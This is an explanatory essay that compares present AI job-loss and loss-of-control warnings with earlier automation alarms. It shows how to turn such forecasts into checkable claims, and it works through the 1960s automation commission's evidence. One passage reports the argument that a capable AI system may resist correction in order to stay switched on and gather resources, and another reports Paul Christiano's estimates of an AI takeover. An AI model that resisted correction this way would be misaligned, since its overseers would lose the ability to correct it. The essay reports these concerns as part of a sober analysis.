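# Telling warranted concern about AI from recurring automation panics

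## What has to be told apart, and why it is hard

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. Since the early nineteenth century, workers, economists and politicians have repeatedly warned that it would leave large numbers of people without jobs. So far, it has not caused lasting mass unemployment. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that can write, program, translate and do a growing range of other mental work, has revived the warning. It has also raised a newer fear, that people may lose control of these systems.

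In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 70 percent of Americans said they expected AI to leave fewer jobs for people, up from 56 percent a year earlier (Roytburg, *AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling prophesy*, 2026). A common reply is that people have had such fears before. An article in The Washington Times (2026) declared the grim forecasts "refuted by history", and *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026) offered history as a guide to times that feel unprecedented. A neutral observer still has to decide whether the present concern rests on evidence or repeats an old pattern in which each generation finds its own machines uniquely frightening.

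A technology alarm is a public warning that a technology will soon cause serious harm. An automation alarm is a technology alarm about machines taking people's work. The strongest automation alarms predict technological unemployment, meaning lasting joblessness caused by machines replacing labour faster than new work appears.

### Warrant and outcome

Concern is warranted when the evidence available at the time supports it, whether or not the harm later comes. The outcome of an alarm still in progress is unknown, and even with hindsight it is a poor guide to whether people were right to worry. Suppose a fortune-teller and an electrician who has found scorched wiring behind a wall both warn a homeowner that the house will burn down this winter. Only the electrician's concern is warranted, regardless of whether the house burns.

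| | The house burns | The house does not burn |
|---|---|---|
| The electrician warns (warranted) | The wiring catches fire | The owner replaces the wiring, or luck holds |
| The fortune-teller warns (unwarranted) | Lightning strikes, and the warning comes true by accident | Nothing happens, and nothing had pointed to a fire |

If the scorched wiring would have caught fire had the owner not replaced it, the fire is a prevented harm, one that did not happen because people acted on the warning. If the wiring would have lasted another fifty years untouched, the electrician gave a false alarm, a warning of harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted. The electrician was right to speak either way, so a false alarm can be warranted. In both cases an observer sees only a house still standing, and anyone who counts every such house as a false alarm will overstate the number of false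 alarms.

The same evidence can also warrant one claim more strongly than another. The electrician's evidence supports "this house may burn" much better than "the whole street will burn". People raising alarms about automation have often mixed limited claims like the first with sweeping ones like the second.

### Five automation alarms

The main ones are these:

- The 1810s: English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machinery between 1811 and 1816, as Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth recount in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015).
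- The 1930s: a 1932 report to US President Herbert Hoover predicted that technological unemployment might soon get worse, according to the World Economic Forum's *Automation anxiety dates back to the late 16th century*.
- The early 1960s: President John F. Kennedy called full employment in the face of automation the decade's major domestic challenge, and Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded him, set up a national commission on the question.
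- The years after 2013: Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University put almost half of US jobs at high risk of automation.
- The present: in July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, sixteen Nobel laureates among them, signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), whose text, as KSAT (2026) reported it, lists "large-scale job displacement" among the risks.

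Someone else would draw up a different list. This one leaves out the New York tailors who threatened to strike over sewing machines in 1850 and Jeremy Rifkin's 1995 bestseller *The End of Work*.

Whether the oldest of these alarms, the Luddites', was warranted depends on which claim is judged. The Luddites in Nottingham, Mokyr and colleagues point out, cared more about low wages and work practices than about machines as such, while the wool-croppers of Yorkshire clearly meant to slow mechanisation. The alarm was wrong as a forecast of a country without work, since the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026). It was much more accurate about particular trades. Factories wiped out the handloom weavers and frame knitters quite rapidly after 1815, and the real incomes of most people who worked at home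 fell while factory wages rose. Susskind, in the lecture *Automation Anxiety* (2025), argues that the Luddites were mistaken about the number of jobs but had legitimate grievances about the pay, quality and status of the work that remained.

A weaver who feared for the trade could point to the widening gap between factory wages and home earnings. Judging the larger claim required knowing what people would do for a living decades later, which nobody knew. David Ricardo, one of the leading economists of the age, is harder to judge because he had an argument but little observation to support it. In 1821 he withdrew his earlier view that machinery benefits everyone. He reasoned that money an employer spends on machines comes out of the funds available for wages, so employment might fall, though he thought this case rather restrictive and expected demand for labour to rise in the long run. Mokyr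 and colleagues treat his mistake about the overall demand for labour as a reason for modern economists to be cautious about announcing the end of work.

### Three claims inside "AI risk"

People use "AI risk" for several dangers at once, a complication that the Luddites' alarm did not have. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, separates malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts job loss under systemic risks and loss of control under malfunctions. Much public argument is less careful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found both critics and believers using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk without distinguishing them.

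Job loss could follow from AI systems that do exactly what their buyers want. Deliberate misuse requires a person who uses a system for fraud, a cyberattack or making a weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and cannot correct. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual reasoning for this last concern. Designers find it hard to state precisely what they want, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Staying switched on and gathering resources help a system reach almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable system may resist when people notice that its goal is wrong and try to change it.

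Job loss and loss of control need separate treatment because evidence about one is often no evidence about the other. The weavers' children found work as engineers and telegraph operators, which is relevant to what AI will do to employment but has almost no bearing on whether engineers can correct a machine that is pursuing the wrong end, a problem the power loom never posed. Writers who want a precedent for the fear of losing control tend to look elsewhere. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places it in a line with nuclear war, resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming, all of which many people expected to destroy civilisation.

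### A smoke detector

People also have to decide which past cases to compare with, and how far new evidence should change the answer, in situations unrelated to AI. For example, a kitchen smoke detector might sound while someone is cooking one evening. In this invented example, a dangerous fire breaks out on 1 cooking evening in 1,000. The detector sounds on 90 percent of evenings with a dangerous fire and 3 percent of evenings without one, mostly because of toast.

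The reference class is the set of past cases we compare the new case to, here cooking evenings in ordinary kitchens. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the feared outcome happened, here 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the alarm is true than if it is false. For the sound of the detector, it is 90 percent divided by 3 percent, or 30.

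Over 10,000 evenings there will be about 10 fires, and the detector will catch 9 of them. On the other 9,990 evenings it will sound about 300 times. So about 9 soundings in 309 mean a fire, which is 3 percent. One can reach the same figure by multiplying odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of a fire were 1 to 999 before the sound and are 30 to 999 after it. The sound is fairly strong evidence, but a fire is still improbable. Even so, it would be foolish not to go and look.

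Now someone in the hall touches the kitchen door and finds it hot. If, on evenings when the detector sounds, a hot door is 100 times more common with a fire than without one, the odds of a fire rise to 3,000 to 999, or a 75 percent chance. The alarm and the hot door together made a fire likely despite the low base rate, though the alarm alone did not.

The choice of reference class matters as much as the evidence. If the house is grouped with those that have bad wiring, where a fire breaks out on 1 evening in 100, the chance of a fire based on the detector alone is 23 percent instead of 3. Two people could agree on everything they heard that evening and still differ eightfold in their estimates, because one assumed an ordinary kitchen and the other assumed bad wiring. Much of the disagreement about AI and jobs likewise comes from using different reference classes. One side compares AI with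 looms and tractors, and the other replies that no earlier machine took over reasoning, which would leave almost no past cases in the right class.

Likelihood ratios also explain a recurring mistake in the older alarms. In 1935 the labour economist Ewan Clague predicted from the unemployment of the Great Depression that machines would keep displacing workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, wrote in 1939 that the unemployment had little to do with machines, and blamed a price system that did not let new jobs form. A collapse in aggregate demand, the total spending on an economy's goods and services, puts millions of people out of work with or without new machines, so mass unemployment gave little reason to prefer Clague's explanation. Journalists repeated the error on a smaller scale when they named the downturn of 1957–58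 the "Automation Recession". The Nobel laureate Robert Shiller recalled, in the essay that Roytburg summarised, that it was later seen as an ordinary cyclical dip.

### "They were wrong before" and "this time is different"

The first of these phrases is a rough statement of a base rate, and it deserves some weight. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* quotes Goldman Sachs analysts, who wrote that predictions of a shrinking need for human labour have "a long history but a poor track record". The Economist concludes that mass unemployment from AI would be unprecedented, because no technology has spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for long. Anyone who predicts it therefore needs strong evidence.

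A poor record cannot do more than that. With the invented rates above, a working detector will give thirty false alarms in a row about four times in ten, so a householder who removes the battery after such a run is making a mistake. Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also objects to how people choose precedents. Anyone who looks for a fear that came to nothing will find one, so a single example is almost no evidence, whereas an unbiased survey of past fears might be some. A list of failed warnings also leaves out dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. To argue from "people panic too easily", one would have to show that panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts anyone has done so.

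Past fears can also be wrongly counted as false alarms. The example that prompted Alexander's post was a supposedly silly old fear of coffee. Rulers had feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people who met in them did go on to help organise revolutions in England and France.

Knowing why the earlier predictions failed would be more useful. According to Mokyr and colleagues, nineteenth-century machines could replace only a limited number of human activities, they raised the demand for mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and new products created whole industries that the economists of the day had not foreseen. The record of failed predictions is a good guide to new ones as long as causes like these last.

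The claim that "this time is different" has the opposite weakness, because people also made it in earlier panics. According to the World Economic Forum, the New York Times told readers in 1933 that "in the lessons of the past there is no reassurance", because the past had never known such momentum. If people make this claim as readily in false alarms as in true ones, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and hearing it should not change anyone's mind.

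Some arguments name specific differences between AI and earlier technologies. Mokyr and colleagues, who are sceptics, granted in 2015 that the machines of the Industrial Revolution could not reason, compare, compute or read, and that if AI continued on its course it was "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different, though they still judged permanent mass unemployment highly unlikely. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people clear roles beside the machine, while AI has improved within a few years and threatens junior staff in many fields at once, as Tawil reports in *The AI Labor Debate* (2026). The economist Anton Korinek, one of the organisers of the July 2026 statement, focuses on time, arguing that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but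 may have only a few years to adapt to AI. *Is This Time Different?*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, holds instead that the full adoption of a new technology still takes decades. These claims about time concern the speed of diffusion, the spread of a technology from first use to common use, which can be measured.

The source of the warnings is also unusual. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) describes the alarm about catastrophic AI as a moral panic, a wave of public fear that casts something as a profound threat to society. The paper considers it an odd case because the main promoters are the heads and investors of the leading AI laboratories. It explains their warnings as marketing, because saying that a product could end civilisation implies that it is powerful. That may be so, but people who build a system can also be the first to see what is wrong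 with it, and a commercial motive alone does not show which explanation is right.

Warranted concern is hard to tell from panic in practice because the decisive evidence tends to come late. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. The Economist expects that if AI is going to disrupt employment, the disruption will show up in a recession, when firms must change to survive. But a recession is also when rising unemployment is the weakest evidence of automation, as the 1930s and 1957–58 showed. Which jobs disappear would be better evidence, since there is no particular reason for an ordinary slump to fall hardest on the work that AI can do.

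## Stating an alarm as claims that can be checked

Evidence can test an alarm only after someone states what the alarm predicts. Most alarms combine several predictions, so the first step is to separate them. Four questions are usually enough: what machines will be able to do, how fast people will adopt them, what the total effect will be, and what remedy that effect calls for. Each answer needs a date and a measure that could prove it wrong.

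Suppose someone warns in 2026 that self-driving lorries will ruin the country's drivers. Spelled out, this invented alarm might become:

- Capability: by 2028 a lorry can drive from Leeds to London with nobody in the cab.
- Adoption: by 2030 haulage firms make a fifth of their long trips this way.
- Effect: by 2032 a quarter fewer people drive lorries for a living.
- Remedy: the state must pay for retraining, because without it most of the drivers who lose their jobs will still be out of work two years later.

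Any of these claims can be true while the next is false. The lorry might work perfectly, but insurers might refuse to cover it. Firms might buy thousands, but cheaper freight might create enough local deliveries to keep every driver busy. The remedy also depends on a forecast that the programme will help drivers find new work faster, which is wrong if drivers in a region without the programme find work just as quickly.

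Anthropic's economists built a model of the American economy that makes the same separation. Users of Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* enter how capable they expect AI to be and how widely they expect people to use it, and the model calculates jobs, growth and unemployment in 2030. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the results for US output, which starts at about $31.0 trillion in January 2026. By January 2030 it reaches $33.6 trillion without AI, $34.1 trillion in a modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in a substantial one and $44.4 trillion in an extreme one. Growth in the extreme scenario is about 9 percent a year, against 2 percent without AI. Unemployment stays within its historical range even when AI doubles the normal growth rate, so in this model a forecast of mass unemployment also implies an unmistakable economic boom.

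### The Triple Revolution memorandum

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent its memorandum to President Johnson on 22 March. Twenty-six people signed the covering letter, and the printed version carried nine more names. They included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Robert Heilbroner, the publisher of *Scientific American*, a retired brigadier general, a Detroit car worker and two leaders of the student left. Only two gave their occupation as consultant on computers or automation. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal signed but noted that he agreed broadly, "though not entirely so".

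The three revolutions were in weapons, in human rights and in "cybernation", the signers' word for joining computers to self-regulating machines. Most of the text was about cybernation, which the signers said produced "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity" that needed less and less human labour. They gave no date because they thought the change had already begun. They also gave no measure of "almost unlimited". They cited the Secretary of Labor's remark that new machines had, on average, skills equal to a high school diploma, and concluded that a person would need at least a diploma to compete.

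They did not predict the pace of adoption, writing that "no responsible observer" would try to describe it exactly. A few lines later, they made the most checkable forecast in the document. Output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the historical average, and they expected it to rise faster "from now on". Anyone could follow that number in government statistics, but the forecast had no end date. It also tested adoption only indirectly, because output per hour can rise when factories recover from a slump and put idle equipment back to work.

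The signers forecast that the total effect would be a permanent jobless class. They added that private industry would create no significant number of jobs "in coming years" if cybernation spread through services as many authorities expected. They thought unemployment was already too high. The official rate had stayed at or above 5.5 percent during the decade, and they estimated that 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official count.

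Two of their arguments made this forecast harder to refute. They called the steady unemployment rate misleading because discouraged people had stopped looking for work, so a falling rate would not necessarily have changed their minds. They also held that unemployment would be several times higher without military and space spending, so they could have credited any good year to the defence budget. Both arguments may have been sound, but a forecaster who relies on them has to say beforehand which measure will be used to test the forecast, such as the share of adults in the labour force.

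As a remedy the signers asked for an unqualified commitment to give every individual and family an adequate income as a matter of right. They did not say how much was adequate. Their programme for the transition was far more exact:

- training for 100,000 additional teachers a year
- 700,000 to 1,000,000 low-cost homes a year
- at least $2 billion a year of public works, with each billion expected to create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs

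Not all the signers accepted it. Robert Theobald, a consulting economist, and James Boggs, the car worker, objected in a footnote that machines would take the new openings too. A reader who accepts or rejects the memorandum as a whole will miss this disagreement, which was about the machines' effects rather than their capabilities.

The covering letter also contained a testable claim about remedies, that Johnson's War on Poverty and new commissions seemed "bound to fall short". If those milder measures were enough to bring unemployment down, the case for a guaranteed income would need a basis other than unemployment.

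### Amodei on entry-level jobs

In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. Counted from the interview, that window runs from May 2026 to May 2030.

The unemployment rate is a good measure, and it was 4.2 percent in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*. The loss of entry-level jobs is harder to count, because someone has to decide which jobs are entry-level and whether a post that a firm stops filling is a lost job. Entry-level jobs can also disappear without unemployment rising, because young people shut out of law and consulting might find work elsewhere.

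The word "could" makes the warning harder to check than either number does. Read strictly, a statement that something could happen is consistent with any outcome. Amodei did not attach a probability, and he added in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that nothing in the essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". An observer can still record what would have to happen by May 2030 for the warning to come true, but cannot say how wrong Amodei would be if it did not.

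The same essay is much more precise about capability. Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote that it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that such systems are likely if AI keeps improving predictably with added computing power for another year or two.

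Amodei told Axios that in as little as a couple of years, companies would shift from using AI to help their staff to using it to do the work. His suggested remedies began with warning people and included a tax of perhaps 3 percent on the revenue AI companies earn each time someone uses a model. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a policy framework that ties its measures to the unemployment rate, according to TechNews' *如果 AI 終使失業率高達 25% 怎麼辦？* (2026). Tying a remedy to a published number lets people who disagree about the forecast agree in advance on what to do if it comes true.

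### Christiano on an AI takeover

The researcher Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported that in Toronto in November 2026 he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". That sets a deadline of November 2029 but doesn't define "high" or "takeover".

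In a lecture that *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length, Christiano partly defined an AI takeover. AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. A few days later, in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

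These figures make the warning easier to check, though testing them will be slow. Suppose a sceptic puts the three-year risk at 1 percent, and development continues at full speed until November 2029 without a takeover. The sceptic gave that outcome a 99 percent chance and Christiano gave it about 50 percent, so the likelihood ratio favours the sceptic by roughly 2 to 1. After a single year without a takeover, with Christiano putting the risk at 10 percent and the sceptic at 1 percent, the ratio is 99 to 90, which is almost no evidence at all. A takeover would prove Christiano right, but too late for anyone to use the information. If governments slow development in the meantime, the 50 percent forecast will not be tested, because it assumes development at full speed.

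The claim about capability is therefore more useful to watch. Christiano told Patel there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down. Readers can check by November 2027 whether that has happened, without waiting for a catastrophe.

Slow adoption of AI is a reason to worry less about jobs, but it offers little reassurance about a takeover. Thousands of firms have to buy and install AI before it can cause mass unemployment, whereas in Christiano's account, a system trained entirely inside a data centre could already be beyond human control.

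Christiano's remedy is for AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He thinks this would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. Without that security, an adversary could steal the work of a laboratory that later slowed down for safety, and race ahead. Someone could support better security for this reason while thinking a takeover very unlikely, or share Christiano's fear but doubt that developers would keep to a pause.

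### A reassurance in the same form

Reassurances are forecasts too. Pethokoukis (2026), in *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, wrote that unemployment is low and fears about automation are spiking, as in the 1960s, and that "maybe history has a lesson for the automation worriers". The natural reading is that today's fears will pass as the earlier ones did.

The description of the present is easy to check, and unemployment of 4.2 percent supports it. Whether "again" is accurate depends on the earlier year chosen, since the 1964 memorandum complained of a rate of 5.5 percent or more. The lesson becomes a forecast only with a number and a date, such as unemployment below 6 percent through 2030 except in a recession. It also needs a reason, because different evidence would count against different reasons. The fears might pass because AI proves less capable than its makers hope, because firms are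 slow to use it, or because new work replaces the old.

| | 1964 memorandum | Amodei | Christiano | Pethokoukis's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Almost unlimited output with ever less labour; no date or measure | "Powerful AI", perhaps by 2027 or 2028, perhaps much later | One-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027 if nobody slows down | None |
| Adoption | Productivity growth to rise above 3.5% a year; no end date | Firms turn to AI to do the work itself, from about 2027 | One data centre may be enough | None |
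| Effect | No significant private job creation "in coming years"; a permanent jobless class | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone and unemployment at 10–20% by May 2030 | Takeover by November 2029, about 50% likely at full speed | Fears pass, as in the 1960s; no date or measure |
| Remedy | A guaranteed income for everyone | A tax of about 3% on AI revenue; measures tied to unemployment | No new training algorithms until security improves, perhaps 6–12 months | None |
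| What would count against it | Years of slower productivity growth; strong private hiring | Unemployment below 10% up to May 2030 | No superintelligence by November 2027 at full speed (weak evidence) | Nothing, until someone adds a number and a date |

### How the step goes wrong

A forecast without a date can never be proved wrong, because its defenders can always say it is late. Moving the date has much the same effect. In January 2026, Amodei repeated his forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear within one to five years (Fortune, 2026). Counting from then, rather than from his first statement, moves the deadline from May 2030 to January 2031. The simplest protection is to keep the original deadline and score each repetition as a new forecast.

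People also mistake a claim about what AI can do for a claim about its effect on jobs. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year which could serve as a mid-level software engineer. He expected the need for human coders to fall eventually, but the date he gave was for the capability. Axios presented his statement as a claim that mid-level coders would be "unnecessary soon", perhaps within the calendar year. The memorandum's remark about machines with high school diplomas can be misread in the same way, since a machine that matches a school-leaver on some average of skills may still be unable to do any particular school-leaver's job.

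Some claims are changed after they fail. Martin Ford argued in *Rise of the Robots* (2015) that the memorandum's forecasts of declining employment had been premature, not wrong, and pointed to stagnant wages and labour's shrinking share of national income. Those trends deserve attention, but they are not the measures the signers chose, and half a century is much longer than "coming years" suggests. Ford's argument is best treated as a new alarm with its own date and measure, and the old one judged as written.

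Revising a forecast before its deadline is more respectable, provided people keep both versions. In May 2026 Amodei suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. A month later, Lichtenberg reported, Amodei said lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. Neither remark cancels the May 2025 forecast, whose deadline is May 2030.

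A reassurance is hard to check when it is too vague to be proved wrong. Brookings' *For the Last Time, Robots Do NOT Cause Unemployment*, an opinion piece from 2013, called it nearly certain that people in 2040 would not regret having ignored the "technophobia" of the day, which gives a date but no measure. The piece also cited a forecast that had both, by the economic historian Robert Fogel, that Americans would gain more leisure between 1995 and 2040 than in the previous 115 years, but the writer admitted not knowing whether Fogel would be right. The piece even allowed that technology might cut the demand for labour by a quarter, since everyone might then work 25 percent less, so a very large loss of work would not have counted against it.

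Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, made a forecast that is easier to check. Lichtenberg reported that in July 2026 McCrory predicted AI would not push up unemployment "noticeably" over the following year. "Noticeably" is loose, and a forecast limited to the effect of AI leaves room for argument about causes, but by July 2027 the unemployment rate will provide a rough test. McCrory could be right without Amodei being wrong, because the period Amodei gave ends almost three years later.

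## How the 1960s commission tested the automation alarm

Five months after the signers of the Triple Revolution memorandum wrote to President Johnson, he signed a law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to examine the same fears. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission separated these fears into claims about the pace of technical change, the number of jobs and the kind of people who could fill them, and looked for data on each.

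### Origin and members

At the end of the Korean War in 1953, about 3 percent of American workers were unemployed. The rate then rose and fell with business conditions, but it was higher at each business-cycle peak than at the previous one. In May 1961, just after a recession, it reached 7.1 percent, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. That February, Time magazine had reported in "The Automation Jobless" that many labour experts put much of the blame on machines. The experts worried even more that new industries might create too few jobs to make up for those already lost. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" in the press and the public by the middle of the decade, with interest groups demanding action while they fought over what it should be.

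Senators introduced several competing bills, which appear in *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (U.S. Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare, 1964). Jacob Javits of New York wanted a commission on workers displaced by automation and other economic change. Philip Hart of Michigan wanted one to find out how new technology, much of it federally funded, could meet the needs of towns and industries. Javits's bill also included the dispute's central question, which was how the general level of unemployment was related to the effects of technical progress on particular workers. Johnson signed Public Law 88-444, which covered both men's concerns, on 19 August 1964, when unemployment was 5.1 percent.

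Johnson appointed fourteen members that December. The only two economists were the chairman, Howard Bowen, who was president of the University of Iowa, and Robert Solow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Other members included the sociologist Daniel Bell of Columbia University, Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers, two other union leaders, the heads of Texas Instruments and Polaroid, and Whitney Young of the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation. Thomas Watson Jr., chairman of the computer maker IBM, joined in July 1965 after another member died. He dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because IBM sold them.

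### Productivity

If machines were taking over work at a revolutionary pace, an hour of human labour should have been producing far more than before. The Commission found no direct way to measure technical change, so it used output per man-hour, the value of a year's goods and services divided by the hours people worked to produce them. That figure also rises when workers are healthier, are better schooled or have more equipment, but a technical change large enough to disrupt the whole economy should still show up in it.

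Output per man-hour in private business grew by about 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Excluding farming, the rate rose only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. Much of the acceleration therefore came from cotton pickers, combine harvesters and fertiliser, and had little to do with the computers and self-regulating machines that frightened the memorandum's signers. The earlier period also included the Depression, which made it a low base for comparison.

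The Commission thought faster productivity growth was enough to explain why people felt that everything was changing around them. At 2 percent a year, output per hour of work doubles in 36 years, while at 3 percent it doubles in about 24, not much more than half a working lifetime.

A productivity figure covers only machines already in use, though, and someone could still believe that the revolution was waiting in the laboratories.

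### From discovery to market

To deal with that possibility, the Commission asked how long a discovery takes to affect the economy. In a study for the Commission, Frank Lynn traced 20 major innovations from the basic discovery to the first commercial product. He divided that time into an incubation period, which ended when someone saw the commercial potential and put up money, and a development period, which ended when the product or process went on the market.

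| Period | Incubation (years) | Development (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–1944 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–1964 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Nearly all of the gain came from spotting the commercial use sooner. Consumer products took 20 years on average, and industrial products took 34. Once on the market, innovations spread much faster between the wars than at the start of the century, but only slightly faster again after 1945.

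Edwin Mansfield studied how 12 innovations, including the diesel locomotive and the continuous mining machine, spread through four industries. He found only a slight and unclear tendency for innovations to spread faster than in the past. In his sample, about 14 years passed between an invention and its first commercial use, and another 1 to 15 years passed before half the firms in the industry had adopted it.

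The Commission concluded from these studies that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach even small-scale commercial use, and perhaps another 5 to have a large economic effect. On that timetable, a discovery made in 1966 would reach the market around 1980 and have a large effect around 1985. Most of what could disturb employment by the mid-1970s therefore had to be in commercial development already, where people could see it. This reasoning allowed the members to make a ten-year forecast. They judged that the pace of change had increased and might increase further, but that no sharp break had occurred or was likely within the decade.

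The Commission relied heavily on limited evidence. Lynn's sample had twenty innovations across three periods, or about seven per period, and the Commission conceded that a small number of case studies could not be conclusive. Commercial development of all twenty had begun by 1950, so none came from the decade that set off the alarm. A timetable based on averages also cannot rule out one technology moving much faster than the rest.

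### The arithmetic of unemployment

Rapid productivity growth does not have to put anyone out of work, because people may buy the extra output. The Commission's rule for how much they have to buy starts from an identity:

total output = output per hour × hours per worker × number of workers

For small yearly changes, the growth rates of the three terms on the right add up to the growth rate of output. The unemployment rate stays level when the number of people in work grows as fast as the labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one. Putting labour force growth in place of employment growth, and remembering that hours per worker were slowly falling, gives:

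output growth needed = productivity growth + labour force growth − yearly fall in hours

The Commission expected output per hour in the whole economy, government included, to grow by about 2.8 percent a year, and the labour force by 1.9 percent. Hours per worker had been falling by 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year. So output had to grow by 4.3 or 4.4 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising.

The American economy had seldom, if ever, grown faster than 3.5 percent a year for long. If it had kept growing at 3.5 percent with the other figures unchanged, employment would have grown by about 1 percent a year while the labour force grew by 1.9 percent, and unemployment would have risen from 4 percent to nearly 8 percent in five years. An observer in 1971 might well have blamed computers, even though technical progress had not sped up.

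The Commission applied the same reasoning to the years that had caused the alarm. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by only 2.4 percent a year, and another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising. After 1960 output grew by just over 4.5 percent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965.

These figures contain a point against the alarm that the members did not draw out. If growth of 2.8 percent would have held unemployment steady between 1953 and 1960, while the labour force grew by 1.5 percent a year, then output per hour must have been growing by less than 2 percent a year. That is well below the postwar trend. The Commission wrote that productivity was rising faster than usual in the late 1950s, but over the seven years as a whole its own rule implies the opposite. Unemployment crept up during a period of rather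 slow productivity growth, which is not what one would expect if machines were rapidly replacing people. (Slack business can itself hold productivity down, since firms keep staff who have too little to do, so the point is suggestive and no more.)

An accounting identity doesn't show which of its terms caused a change. Unemployment would also have risen less if productivity had grown more slowly, or if fewer people had wanted jobs. The Commission admitted that "arithmetic is not enough" and chose to blame demand partly because a government could and should change it. Holding back productivity would have been "utterly self-defeating" for wages and living standards.

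The economist Wassily Leontief, who reviewed the report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966, objected that if unemployment is by definition a failure to spend enough, then more spending is by definition the cure. To answer him, the Commission needed evidence of what happened when the government raised demand.

### A queue for jobs

Some people made the narrower claim that machines were making work too difficult for those with little schooling. Plenty of evidence supported this. Professional and technical workers had grown from 6.6 percent of the employed in 1947 to 12.2 percent in 1964, and unemployment was concentrated among people who had left school early.

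The Commission explained the same facts by describing the labour market as a long queue. Employers rank everyone who wants work and hire from the front until they have enough people. They use schooling as a convenient way to rank applicants, whether or not the job requires it, and many also discriminate by race, age or sex. How far back in the queue they hire depends on total spending in the economy.

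In a town with 100 workers and 94 jobs, where employers always hire the most educated workers first, the six people without work would be the six with the least schooling, even if every job were sweeping floors. If an evening school gave those six a diploma, they would get jobs and six others would lose theirs. If employers needed three more sweepers, they would hire them from among the unemployed.

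On this view, workers with little schooling had fallen behind because other workers had become better educated. The share of workers who had finished high school rose from 43.3 percent in 1952 to 57.5 percent in 1965. Black workers were in the worst position because they had received poorer schooling and also faced discrimination. In 1964 the unemployment rate of nonwhite workers was 9.8 percent, about twice that of white workers.

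The two explanations predict different things in a boom. If machines have put the available jobs beyond the reach of people with little schooling, employers will run short of skilled staff while the unschooled stay idle. If employers are working their way down a queue, the people at the back should gain most. This is what happened to unemployment rates in 1965:

| Schooling | From | To | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the starting rate |
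|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years or less | 7.6% | 5.9% | 1.7 | 22% |
| High school only | 4.8% | 4.1% | 0.7 | 15% |
| College degree | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.1 | 7% |

The last column shows each fall in proportion to the starting rate, because a group with a high rate has further to fall. By this measure too, people with the least schooling gained most. The Commission called the evidence on skills "at best fragmentary" but was impressed by this part of it.

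### The 1964 tax cut as an experiment

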